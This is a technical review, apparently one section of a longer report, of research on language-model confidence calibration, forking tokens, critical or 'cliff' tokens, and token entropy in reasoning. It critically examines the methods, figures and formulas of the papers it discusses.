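This doesn't show that token probabilities are better in general. Three of the four models were limited to three tokens per answer, so they couldn't reason first, and token probabilities also did well in the vision-language experiments when the models didn't reason.

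Welch and colleagues also tested a score that falls between the two measures. They asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". With reasoning, this score was better calibrated in 10 of the 16 cases and worse calibrated in 6, including all four models on OK-VQA.

### Does more reasoning improve the stated number?

Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about this. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, found that reasoning helps. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that more of it makes models overconfident. But they measured different things:

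| | Yoon and colleagues | Lacombe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six reasoning models with about 32 billion parameters and their non-reasoning counterparts | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Tasks | Trivia and difficult multiple-choice questions | Statements from climate reports; possible causes of cancer |
| What varied | Whether the model reasons at length | The reasoning budget, from 0 to 24,576 tokens |
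| What the confidence is about | The model's own answer | Experts' confidence in a claim |
| Main measures | Calibration error, squared error, ranking | Match with the experts' label; average over- or underestimate |

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the trivia set TriviaQA, for example, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had a calibration error of 0.129, while a reasoning model built from the same base model had an error of 0.042. Their accuracies were almost equal, at 71.8% and 72.7%, so the gain in calibration didn't come from knowing more answers.

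Two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical results in every column of the main tables, which casts doubt on the count of 33. If the match is a copying error, six of the 36 comparisons are unreliable, though the rest still clearly support the same conclusion.

An experiment by Yoon and colleagues suggests that reasoning improved calibration because it included the alternatives the model considered and the points where it changed course. They had GPT-4.1 cut these from one model's reasoning, leaving only the steps that supported its final answer. On TriviaQA, the calibration error rose from 0.042 to 0.161, slightly worse than with no reasoning (0.150), while accuracy stayed at 73%.

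This fits the vision-language results. A model becomes more confident in its conclusion, right or wrong, when its reasoning goes straight there. If it tries out alternatives first, the text expresses doubt that the model can use when it reports its confidence. However, another model did the editing, so the shortened text may have been unusual input.

Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess whether climate scientists had labelled statements with low, medium, high or very high confidence. Its guesses were on average 6% above the experts' level without reasoning and 21.3% above it with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On a second dataset, about whether substances and exposures cause cancer, the overestimate rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

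The experiment shows that reasoning made the model overrate the evidence for scientific claims, but it doesn't measure calibration as this report uses the term. If the experts chose "medium" and the model chose "high", the model counts as overconfident. But if it had been asked how sure it was of that choice, it might have reported 40%, which could be perfectly calibrated.

The effect of length wasn't steady either. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small token budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. Accuracy rose to 88.3% when the model could search the web, but the climate reports print the experts' label at the end of each statement, so the model may have found the answers there.

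There is little disagreement about the effect of length itself. Yoon and colleagues also tried to make reasoning models think longer by adding the word "Wait" at the end of their reasoning, but calibration didn't reliably improve. Considering alternatives seems to be what helps, and a larger reasoning budget doesn't guarantee that a model will do so.

### Rewarding calibrated numbers

Developers commonly train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by claiming certainty. Damani and colleagues change this with a second term based on the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts:

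Brier score = (q − a)²

Here q is the stated confidence, and a is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being correct and the stated confidence is 95%. The score is 0.0025 if the answer is correct and 0.9025 if it is wrong, which averages 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.4 × 0.9025 = 0.3625. If the stated confidence is 60% instead, the average is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

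For an answer with probability p of being correct, the average works out as:

E[Brier score] = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The model can't reduce the first part by stating a different number, and the second part is zero only when q equals p. A measure that gives forecasters their best average score when they state the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

The Brier score alone would be a dangerous reward. A model could give an answer that is certain to be wrong, state a confidence of 0 and get a perfect score. Damani and colleagues therefore combine it with the reward for correctness. They call the method Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards, or RLCR:

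reward = a − (q − a)²

The average reward is then p² − (q − p)². The model does best by stating q = p, which gives an average reward of p². That reward is highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be correct.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work here because it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than a real attempt. It penalises confident errors without limit, and an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns at most 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0.

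Damani and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, from some of which they had removed the paragraphs needed for the answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six datasets it hadn't trained on:

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
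| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the method removed nearly all the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. On the other datasets, its error was 0.21, which is half that of ordinary training but seven times the HotpotQA figure. A user who trusted the stated percentages because they were accurate on HotpotQA would be misled on the other datasets.

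Training on mathematics gave similar results, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other subjects. A variant first trained on 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis had an error of 0.18 on other subjects, but its accuracy there fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the extra training made the model lose some of its knowledge.

The reward mattered more than the instruction to reflect. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its HotpotQA error only from 0.37 to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even when it skipped the analysis.

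Stated confidences can also be checked without an answer key. If only one answer to a question can be right, the confidences a model states for different answers across several runs shouldn't add up to more than 1. In the two-route example, a model that stated its final-answer confidence would fail this check by giving 0.99 for X after route A and 0.95 for Y after route B. With RLCR, the sums were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar datasets they were often higher, though closer to 1 than with ordinary training.

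### Training against disagreement between samples

Jenane and colleagues take the target for the stated number from repeated sampling. For each training question, they draw several responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, turn each into a vector that represents its meaning, and measure how far the vectors spread. The measure is an entropy:

H = −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a matrix of similarities between the responses, scaled to add up to 1. If all responses have the same meaning, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is 0. If K responses have nothing in common, every eigenvalue is 1/K and the entropy is log K. Platt scaling then converts this entropy into a probability of error.

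In training, the model is given a question and an answer it produced earlier, reasons about its uncertainty and outputs a number. The closer the number is to the target, the higher the reward. After training, the model can produce in one run an estimate that would otherwise take many samples. This estimate recovers some of the information about other paths that final-answer confidence leaves out.

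The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.07 on trivia questions like those in training, and from 0.32 to 0.03 on GSM8K, which was not part of the training. Jenane and colleagues also trained a version with the Brier score, and its error was 0.16 on the trivia questions and 0.33 on GSM8K. That version isn't a fair test of RLCR, because it used only the Brier term and worked with fixed answers.

Although the two versions' calibration differed by a factor of ten, their confidence separated correct from incorrect GSM8K answers about equally well, with AUROC values of 0.667 and 0.669.

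Low error on one unfamiliar dataset, with one model, is encouraging but limited evidence. Because of the target it uses, the training also rewards the model for stating little doubt about a false claim if the model repeats that claim in every sample.

### Estimates before the end

In *Mind the Generation Process*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) present FineCE, a method that trains a model to estimate how likely it is to end up with the correct answer at any point in a text, not only at the end. To create the training data, they cut responses off partway, let the model continue each fragment many times at a high temperature, and count how many continuations reach the correct answer. If 7 of 10 do, the fragment gets a label of 0.7.

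This quantity refers to the *correct* answer, unlike the answer probability tracked through the text in the previous section, so creating the labels requires an answer key. The labels also describe the model at the temperature used for the continuations.

Sampling after every token would take too much computation, so Han and colleagues group similar fragments and continue only one from each group. Once trained, the model makes its estimates at selected points, such as the ends of paragraphs or every 50 tokens.

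For Llama2-13B on GSM8K, FineCE's estimate after the first paragraph had a calibration error of 0.093, compared with 0.192 for the better of two earlier step-by-step methods. Its AUROC was 0.738, compared with 0.605. The advantage was smaller for a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B. Just before the last paragraph of the response, FineCE ranked answers no better than the earlier method (AUROC was 0.653 for both), although its calibration error was lower (0.144 compared with 0.204).

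The estimates didn't always become more accurate as the model wrote more. For Llama3.1-8B, the calibration error was 0.157 after the first paragraph of its solution and 0.173 just before the last.

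## Can a single token change the answer?

Only experiments can show whether the probability of an answer changes in one jump or in many small steps. Researchers test this by going through a finished text and, at each position, swapping in another token the model could easily have written and letting the model continue from there.

Bigelow and colleagues did this in 2024 with a method they call Forking Paths Analysis. Their "forking tokens hypothesis" is that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can greatly change the outcome. The hypothesis would be trivial without the word "probable". A story that starts "Billy woke up in a" will go differently after "hotel" than after "spaceship". It would also change after "coconut", but a model would almost never write that.

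### How Forking Paths Analysis works

The procedure has six steps:

1. The model reasons through the question and answers it once, by greedy decoding. This text is the base path.
2. At each position in the base path, the researchers list every token that had a probability of at least 5% there, up to a maximum of ten.
3. For each listed token, they give the model the question, the base path up to that position and the token itself, and sample 30 continuations.
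4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.
5. The researchers combine the answers into an outcome distribution for each token, and then into one for each position.
6. They fit a statistical model to find positions where the outcome distribution changes abruptly.

In step 5, every listed token gets 30 continuations whether its probability is 5% or 90%, so the average over tokens has to be weighted by their probabilities:

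oₜ = Σ_w p(w | text so far) × oₜ,w

Here oₜ,w is the outcome distribution after token w, and oₜ is the distribution for the position as a whole. Suppose a position has two plausible tokens, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. After the first, 27 of 30 continuations end in X, and after the second, 6 of 30 do. The probability of X at this position is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

In step 6, Bigelow and colleagues reduce each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start of the text. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two distributions. They then fit straight lines to the curve of distances and estimate how many breaks between lines, called change points, the fit needs.

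All this sampling is expensive. One question takes about a million tokens, which cost about $2 with the model they used.

### What it found in GPT-3.5

That model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which newer models have long since replaced, so the rates below are history. Bigelow and colleagues tested it on seven tasks with about 30 questions each:

| Task | What the model has to do | Questions with at least one change point |
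|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip | Track whether a coin is still heads up | 0% |
| StoryCloze | Write a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| GSM8K | Solve grade-school mathematics problems | 27% |
| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice algebra problems | 30% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts | 32% |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions from many subjects | 43% |
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |

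These rates are rough because each task had 30 questions. The 27% for GSM8K is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 44%.

The clearest case is a HotpotQA question about an American actress. The correct answer is Robin Tunney, and over the first part of the base path, the outcome distribution was stable with her as the leading answer. The model then began its reasoning by misidentifying the actress born on June 19, 1972, as Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. At the token "Mia", the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara. In the next reasoning step, the model also falsely stated that Mia Sara had been in the film in question, but the answer had already changed.

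Bigelow and colleagues put the confidence at about 40% at the first token of this text and about 100% at the last. They also compared three simpler estimates for the same question. When they sampled 300 complete responses from the start, the most common answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. When they appended "Therefore, the answer is:" to the base path, the model gave the wrong answer, Mia Sara, a probability near 100%. When they asked the model for its confidence in words, it was also nearly certain of Mia Sara.

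Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" at that position led to a completely different outcome distribution. This is unsurprising, since the reasoning later uses the name.

Bigelow and colleagues found two change points in a GSM8K problem about the price of electricity. Both are opening parentheses that introduce information the solution doesn't need, such as a unit. The second comes after the model had written "weekly consumption". The leading answer was $3,528 if the next token was an opening parenthesis and $504 if it was "by". The larger figure is seven times the smaller, so the continuations may have differed on whether to multiply by the days of the week.

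Both answers are wrong. The correct answer, $21, was the most likely at the start but disappeared partway through the base path. A fork can therefore change one wrong answer to another, and avoiding the parenthesis wouldn't have made this solution correct.

Many of the change points are less remarkable than these. In a physics question from MMLU, the distribution stayed uncertain until the model wrote its result, 9.8. The correct answer was 8.9, and the first digit determined which answer the model gave, with a probability of 54% for 9 and 29% for 8. In LastLetter, the distribution often stayed uncertain until the final answer tokens. LastLetter and MMLU have the highest rates in the table, and in both, many change points came close to the end. A good part of the 63% and the 43% therefore probably reflects uncertainty about the answer that lasted until the model wrote it, rather than an innocent-looking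 word that diverted the reasoning.

The rates also depend on settings that Bigelow and colleagues chose by hand. Their software rescales each curve before searching for change points, so it reported too many in curves that hardly changed. To address this, they tuned a noise setting and added a little random noise to the data. They chose the distance measure whose results best matched what they saw in the curves. These choices are reasonable for an exploratory study, but others would have given different percentages.

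### Adding up small risks

Change points only show forks that the base path took. An alternative token that the model didn't write may also have led to a quite different answer. For these cases, Bigelow and colleagues use survival analysis, a method from medical statistics for estimating how long patients live.

They compare the outcome distribution after each alternative with the one after the token in the base path. If the distance exceeds a threshold, usually 0.6, the alternative counts as a fork. With two possible answers, 0.6 is a shift of 42 percentage points, for example from 50% to 92%. The hazard at a position is the total probability of the forking alternatives there:

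h(t) = Σ p(w | text so far), over the alternatives w that count as forks

The survival rate is the chance of getting through the whole text without drawing any of them. At each token, the chance of avoiding a fork is 1 minus the hazard, so the standard formula multiplies these:

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T))

Small hazards compound quickly. With a hazard of 1% at each of 200 tokens, the survival rate is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a hazard of 5% at 40 of the tokens and none at the other 160, the survival rate is also about 13%.

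The 2024 preprint prints a different formula, one minus the product of the hazards:

S(T) = 1 − h(1) × h(2) × … × h(T)

This can't be right, because survival would become more certain as the risks accumulate. With the same 1% hazards, the formula gives 0.99 after one token, 0.9999 after two and practically 1 after 200. A single token with zero hazard would make the result exactly 1. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2025 repeats the formula. However, the survival curves in both versions fall as the text gets longer, and the average final values range from 0.13 for MMLU to 0.33 for AQuA. The printed formula would hardly ever produce such numbers, so the calculation presumably used the standard one.

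Even with the right formula, a survival rate of 13% doesn't mean that 87% of runs give a different answer. An alternative that lowers the probability of X from 100% to 55% counts as a fork, even though X is still the more likely answer. Also, a random run usually leaves the base path early through a harmless change of wording, so it never reaches the later forks on that path. It may reach other forks, but the survival rate covers only the base path.

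The average survival rate of 0.20 on CoinFlip also looks doubtful. Bigelow and colleagues found no change points on this task, and they describe GPT-3.5 as certain of its answer from the beginning on most questions. The method ignores alternatives below 5%, so the smallest possible hazard is 5%. An alternative with that probability and a 42-point shift would lower the leading answer to at most 98% at that position. If the leading answer stays above 98% throughout most questions, those questions can't have any forks. Their survival rates should then be 1, and the average should be well above 0.20.

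Across all tasks, texts with more change points were no more likely to have low survival rates. Bigelow and colleagues take this to mean that their two analyses find different forks. The result would look the same if one analysis were mostly picking up noise.

### Counting the same probability twice

The way the samples are combined may be one source of such noise. According to the 2024 paper, each sampled continuation is weighted by its probability before the answers are added up, and the conference version keeps this step. But likely continuations already appear more often among the samples, so weighting them this way counts their probability twice.

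On average, this has the same effect as squaring the probability of every text and rescaling. In the earlier example with four reasoning paths, squaring put Y ahead of X, even though X was the more probable answer.

The weights also favour short texts. If tokens have an average probability of 0.9, a continuation that is 20 tokens longer than another gets about an eighth of its weight. One or two of the 30 samples can then outweigh the rest. If 27 continuations answer "no" and 3 answer "yes", but one of the three is much more probable than the other 29 continuations, the weighted distribution would be almost entirely "yes", and a harmless token would look like a fork. This might explain the survival rate on CoinFlip.

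The weights on the alternative tokens in step 5, however, are necessary because the researchers chose those tokens and gave each the same number of continuations.

The HotpotQA finding doesn't depend on the extra weights. The 300 responses sampled from the start favoured Robin Tunney, the base path ended with Mia Sara as the near-certain answer, and the two diverge at a name that the later reasoning uses. The survival rates are far less reliable, because they depend on comparing many pairs of distributions with 30 samples each.

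The greedy base path is a further limitation because the martingale property doesn't apply along it. Change points may also be more or less frequent in greedy texts than in the texts users get with ordinary sampling.

### Many more samples

An outcome distribution estimated from 30 samples is imprecise even without faulty weights. If the true probability of an answer is 50%, the estimate will typically be off by about 9 percentage points, and by a different amount at the next token. The plotted curve would therefore look jagged even if the true probability stayed constant. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) drew many more samples to separate this sampling noise from real changes.

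They used two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled into a Llama model. The questions came from tinyMMLU, a selection of 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The base path was again greedy, and the alternatives again needed a probability of at least 5%. They sampled 200 continuations for each alternative, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the DeepSeek model, whose texts are much longer. On two questions, they sampled up to 1,000 continuations with Llama. The 100 questions took 1.77 billion tokens.

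With 1,000 samples, most of the jaggedness disappeared. The outcome distribution was flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, separated by a few sharp changes. On one question, the real breaks were hard to tell from noise with 20 samples at every second token, but were clear with 1,000 samples at every token.

To measure the noise, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues split the 1,000 samples into separate groups of equal size and compared the distributions that the groups gave for the same position. Their measure is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. (Between 50/50 and 60/40, it is 0.1.) For independent samples, theory predicts that this distance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size:

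noise ∝ 1/√S

Quadrupling the number of samples halves the typical error. When the true probability is 50%, that error is 9.1 percentage points with 30 samples, 3.5 with 200 and 1.6 with 1,000.

On a plot with logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line with a slope of −0.5. The measured slope was −0.49 on the two questions. For the full dataset, the paper's main text and appendix give slightly different slopes, all between −0.46 and −0.48.

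This result alone doesn't show that the true curve is smooth. Estimates from two groups of samples at the same position would converge at that rate even if the true probabilities jumped at every token, because the test never compares one position with the next. The evidence for smoothness is the shape of the curve with 1,000 samples and the improvement in accuracy when estimates from few samples were averaged over neighbouring positions. If neighbouring tokens had very different outcome distributions, averaging would have made the estimates worse.

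The noise test does help show whether the samples were weighted. *Forking Fast* also describes its samples as weighted by the probability of each continuation, but its formula for the noise treats them as plain counts. The measured noise was within 2% of what plain counts would give. Weighting would have let a few samples dominate each estimate, which should have made the noise much larger. So *Forking Fast* probably didn't count probabilities twice.

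### From chaos to a few sharp turns

In 2024, Bigelow and colleagues concluded that the uncertainty in GPT-3.5's text was "considerably more chaotic" than its confident final answers suggested. Later results support only part of this. Sharp forks, where a single token changes the likely answer, are real, since they remain when sampling noise is removed. But the small fluctuations at every token come mostly from small samples and don't show that every word could change the answer.

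Forks also weren't rare in the new data. Of the 100 questions, 35 appear to have had a jump of more than 0.15 between neighbouring positions, and 21 a jump of more than 0.20. Because *Forking Fast* tested other models and didn't repeat the GPT-3.5 experiments, it can't show which of the 2024 change points were real. A collapse like the one at "Mia" is much too large to be noise of this kind, but a rise or fall of ten points in one of the old curves may well be noise.

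Bigelow, Zur and colleagues used this picture to reduce the number of samples needed. Their smoothing model first divides the text at detected change points. Within each segment, it pools the answer counts of neighbouring positions, giving closer ones more weight. It never pools across segments, so abrupt changes in the answer counts are not smoothed away. The model's settings are chosen by testing how well one part of the samples predicts the rest.

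With 30 samples at every token, smoothing helped as much as taking 7.3 times as many samples. With samples at every fourth token, it helped as much as taking 3.3 times as many. The benefit shrinks as the number of samples grows, and it was gone at 100 samples for every fourth token.

The cuts make little difference to the average error but a large difference to the error at forks. At a fork in one text by the DeepSeek model, the error was 0.009 with the cuts and 0.272 without them. The continuations there stopped reaching an answer rather than switching to another one. Skipping positions can also increase the error near forks. With 30 samples at every fourth token, that error was 0.067. At every sixteenth token it was 0.159, and wider gaps hardly increased it further because the method had already missed the fork.

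Smoothing works least well near forks with large jumps, where it would matter most. It improved the estimates near jumps of about 0.10, but the advantage faded at 0.15, and at 0.20 the smoothed curve was slightly worse than the raw data. The method's uncertainty ranges are also too narrow. On the two questions used to develop it, ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time contained it only 48% to 64% of the time, so Bigelow, Zur and colleagues advise against using them.

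The scope is also narrow. Both models are small, all the questions are multiple choice, and continuations are at most 400 tokens long for Llama and 1,536 for the DeepSeek model. Larger models that reason over tens of thousands of tokens could behave differently. According to the paper, an AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction. The conclusions are plausible, but an independent replication would be welcome.

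### Tokens that lose the right answer

A fork can lead to a right or wrong answer, but other researchers have looked specifically for tokens that make a *correct* answer less likely, which requires problems with known solutions. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) took 200 incorrect solutions by Llama-3-8B to mathematics problems and sampled 64 continuations after each token. They call a token critical if none of its continuations is correct and fewer than 5% are correct after each later token. In one solution, the critical token was "owed". When the model had to write something else there, such as "paid", it was much more likely to reach the right answer.

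Such a token appeared in 199 of the 200 solutions. This follows almost automatically from the definition. Every incorrect solution ends with no chance of being correct, so the chance must reach zero at some point and stay low. A more informative result is that banning this one token and sampling again gave a correct answer about 30% of the time.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, describes a similar idea called "pivotal tokens". The developers trained the model to prefer tokens that raised the chance of success over tokens that lowered it. To find these tokens with less computation, they compared the chance of success at the start and end of a stretch of text, and divided the stretch further only if that chance had changed. This method can miss a token that lowers the chance of success if later tokens in the same stretch restore it.

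Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the most careful test in *Cliff Tokens*. They tested seven models with up to 8 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. Unlike Bigelow and colleagues, they drew the base texts at random, using each developer's recommended settings. They sampled 64 continuations from every position and counted the correct ones without weighting them.

A "cliff token" is one where the success rate drops by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling noise:

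drop > 0.1 + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/64 + q(1 − q)/64)

p is the success rate before the token, and q is the rate after it. A drop from 50% to 25% passes this test, but a drop from 50% to 30% doesn't.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B has to find the prime factors of 1,092, which are 2, 2, 3, 7 and 13. It writes 2 × 2 × 7, then another 7 where the 3 should have been, then 13. The model could still have reached the correct answer before it wrote the wrong 7, but most continuations after that token failed, and it answered 22 instead of 25, the sum of the distinct prime factors.

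Ko and colleagues then took the incorrect solutions with at least one cliff token and sampled new continuations, separate from those used to find the cliffs. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, 60% of the continuations were correct when the model started just before the first cliff token, and 23% were correct when it started one token later. When a token is picked for its large drop, part of that drop will be due to bad luck in the original samples, which the new samples don't share.

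Some cliffs may be false alarms. If the success rate stayed at exactly 50% for 300 tokens, about one token would pass the test by chance. That is a high rate, given that only 358 of the 1,610 solutions contained any cliffs.

A solution can still reach the correct answer after a cliff, as 32.4% of those 358 solutions did. In a competition problem that Qwen3-4B solved, the success rate fell from 69% to 34% at one token, and later from 44% to 16% at another. The rate rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

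Neither cliff was the token where the model made its calculation error. Lin and colleagues similarly found that in 65% of the grade-school solutions and 87% of the harder ones, the critical token differed from the token that people had marked as the error. In the harder ones, the critical token came before the marked error more often than after it, so someone looking for the first false statement in a solution may look too late.

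### Why punctuation can matter

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) has examples that help explain the forks at commas and parentheses. Its method weakens language models' tendency to favour common tokens. On three GSM8K problems, Llama-3.2-3B's greedy output with this change was identical to its normal output until a single token, where the two diverged.

In one problem, the model had written "There are 4 friends". Normally it continued with a comma and then left out the host of the birthday party. With the change, it continued with "invited", counted the host and got the right answer. In another problem, it normally continued with a full stop and left out ten copies of a manuscript. In the third, it normally continued with "The" and left out a duration of 24 weeks.

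A comma or full stop can end a phrase before the model has included a fact, and that fact may then be missing from the later calculation. The parenthesis in the electricity problem could have worked in a similar way. But the paper presents the three examples only as illustrations. The change to the model also stayed active after the fork, so the token may not be the only cause of the better answer.

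Many other tokens make almost no difference, and the first token of a solution can be one of them, even though everything else comes after it. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), a paper on training models with automatically checked answers, compared the 20 most likely first tokens for GSM8K solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probabilities of these tokens fell steeply from the first to the twentieth, but the share of correct solutions stayed nearly the same. Solutions that opened with "Convert" or "Initially", the two least likely of the 20, could still reach the correct answer.

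## Does uncertainty at a token mean that the answer is at stake?

The choice of a token can be harmless even when the entropy is high, as the choice of the first token was in the GSM8K solutions. Many researchers still use high entropy as a sign that a token matters. Entropy takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the probabilities anyway, while finding forks by resampling can take thousands of continuations for a single question.

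### How much information a token carries about the answer

Let W be the next token and A the answer that the run will end with, both random given the text so far. The information that W carries about A is the average drop in uncertainty about the answer once we know the token:

I(W; A) = H(A) − H(A | W)

H(A) is the entropy of the outcome distribution before the draw, and H(A | W) is the average entropy of the outcome distributions after it. Information is symmetric, so it also equals the drop in uncertainty about the token for someone who learns the answer:

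I(W; A) = H(W) − H(W | A)

The last term can't be negative, so the information can't exceed H(W), the token entropy. A token with low entropy therefore can't tell us much about the answer on average. A token with high entropy may tell us a lot or nothing:

| Choice | Token entropy (bits) | Information about the answer (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Route A (60%) or route B (40%) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| "so" or "thus", equally likely, with the same outcomes after both | 1 | 0 |
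| A usual token (99%) or a rare one (1%) that reverses the answer | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The first row is the two-route example. The answer's entropy is 0.96 bits before the model takes a route and averages 0.16 bits afterwards, a difference of 0.80 bits.

The last row shows why low entropy doesn't make a token safe. Written out over the possible tokens, the information is:

I(W; A) = Σ_w p(w) × Σ_a p(a | w) log₂ [p(a | w) / p(a)]

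The inner sum measures how far the outcome distribution moves if token w comes up. For the rare token, which completely reverses the outcome, the sum is 6.6 bits, but it has a weight of only 1% in the average. Such risks add up in a long text, as they do in the survival analysis, yet no position with such a token would have unusually high entropy.

### A different meaning of "forking token"

The most influential work on high-entropy tokens is *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), by Wang, Yu and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team and Tsinghua University. They had Qwen3-8B solve problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions and measured the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had an entropy above 0.672.

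The frequent tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were word endings, fragments of code and parts of mathematical expressions. Wang, Yu and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" and conclude that these tokens set the direction of the reasoning.

Here "fork" has the meaning Bigelow and colleagues gave it, which depends on the outcome distribution. Under the entropy definition, an even choice between "so" and "thus" would be a fork.

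The entropy statistics imply that the two definitions differ widely. If a fifth of the tokens have an entropy above 0.672, the average over all tokens is at least 0.134, so a response of 10,000 tokens has a total entropy of at least 1,340 bits (more if the logarithms were natural). AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so the entropy of the answer is at most about 10 bits. The information that the tokens carry about the answer adds up over the text to the entropy of the answer. So more than 99% of the token entropy in such a response must be about something else, such as wording, layout or the order of steps.

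Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the role of high-entropy tokens by varying the temperature either at those tokens or at the low-entropy ones, while keeping the other group at 1. Lowering the temperature hurt accuracy much more at the high-entropy tokens. Raising it did far more damage at the low-entropy tokens, where it could turn the output into nonsense.

Part of this result follows from the entropies alone. At a token with an entropy of 0.01, the top candidate already has nearly all the probability, so lowering the temperature hardly changes anything. Raising it makes very unlikely tokens more likely to be sampled, and a few of them can be enough to ruin a solution, so the test also illustrates this danger. It doesn't show which high-entropy tokens affect the answer, because it changed the temperature at all of them together and measured only accuracy.

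### Training on a fifth of the tokens

The better-known result is about training. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the usual procedure credits or blames every token of a response according to whether the final answer was right. Wang, Yu and colleagues kept only the updates from the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and discarded the rest. These are accuracies in percent:

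| Model | AIME 2025, all tokens | AIME 2025, top 20% | Six benchmarks, all tokens | Six benchmarks, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 26.3 | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.1 | 42.9 | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.6 | 56.7 | 66.6 | 70.7 |

Discarding 80% of the tokens during training did not harm the smallest model and helped the larger ones. Training the 8B model only on the discarded tokens made it markedly worse than training it on all tokens.

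The mathematics of the update partly explains this result, so the result does not prove that high-entropy tokens decide the answer. When the software draws a token that had probability p, the update changes that token's score in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.999, the score barely changes, whatever the token's role in the solution. Low-entropy tokens therefore contribute little to learning even when the training includes them.

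This doesn't explain why the larger models did *better* without them. Wang, Yu and colleagues suggest that the restriction keeps the model exploring for longer. The 32B model's average response also grew from about 5,800 to 7,200 tokens, and the extra reasoning may account for some of the gain. Restricted training also did better with Llama-3.1-8B, but both versions scored so low on AIME that Wang, Yu and colleagues call the result less convincing.

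Training also left the pattern of uncertainty largely unchanged. In the responses of the trained 14B model, about 87% of the positions with the highest entropy were already among the highest for the untrained model. Reinforcement learning thus seems to act mostly on choices where entropy was high before training.

### Most high-entropy tokens don't plan anything

In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared high-entropy tokens with "planning tokens", which organise the reasoning and belong to phrases such as "let's try a different approach" or "we can use the fact that". They classed all other tokens, including calculations, as execution.

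To find such phrases automatically, they extracted sequences of three to five words from successful solutions and grouped those with similar meanings. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions. The idea is that planning phrases recur across many problems, whereas the details of a calculation don't.

Most of the planning tokens were among the 30% of tokens with the highest entropy, but fewer than 10% of the high-entropy tokens were planning tokens. According to Wang, Xu and colleagues, many of the other high-entropy tokens may reflect variations in phrasing or calculation that don't change the plan.

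The second figure is less striking than it looks because planning tokens are rare. If they made up less than 3% of all tokens, they would make up less than 10% of any group containing 30% of the tokens, even if every planning token had high entropy.

The comparison also doesn't show that the remaining high-entropy tokens are harmless. Wang, Xu and colleagues identified planning tokens by how often a phrase recurs and didn't test whether the answer changes when the model writes something else. A wrong digit in a calculation can ruin the solution even though it isn't a planning token, like the wrong 7 among the prime factors of 1,092. And a planning phrase may not affect the answer if every approach the model might try leads to the same result.

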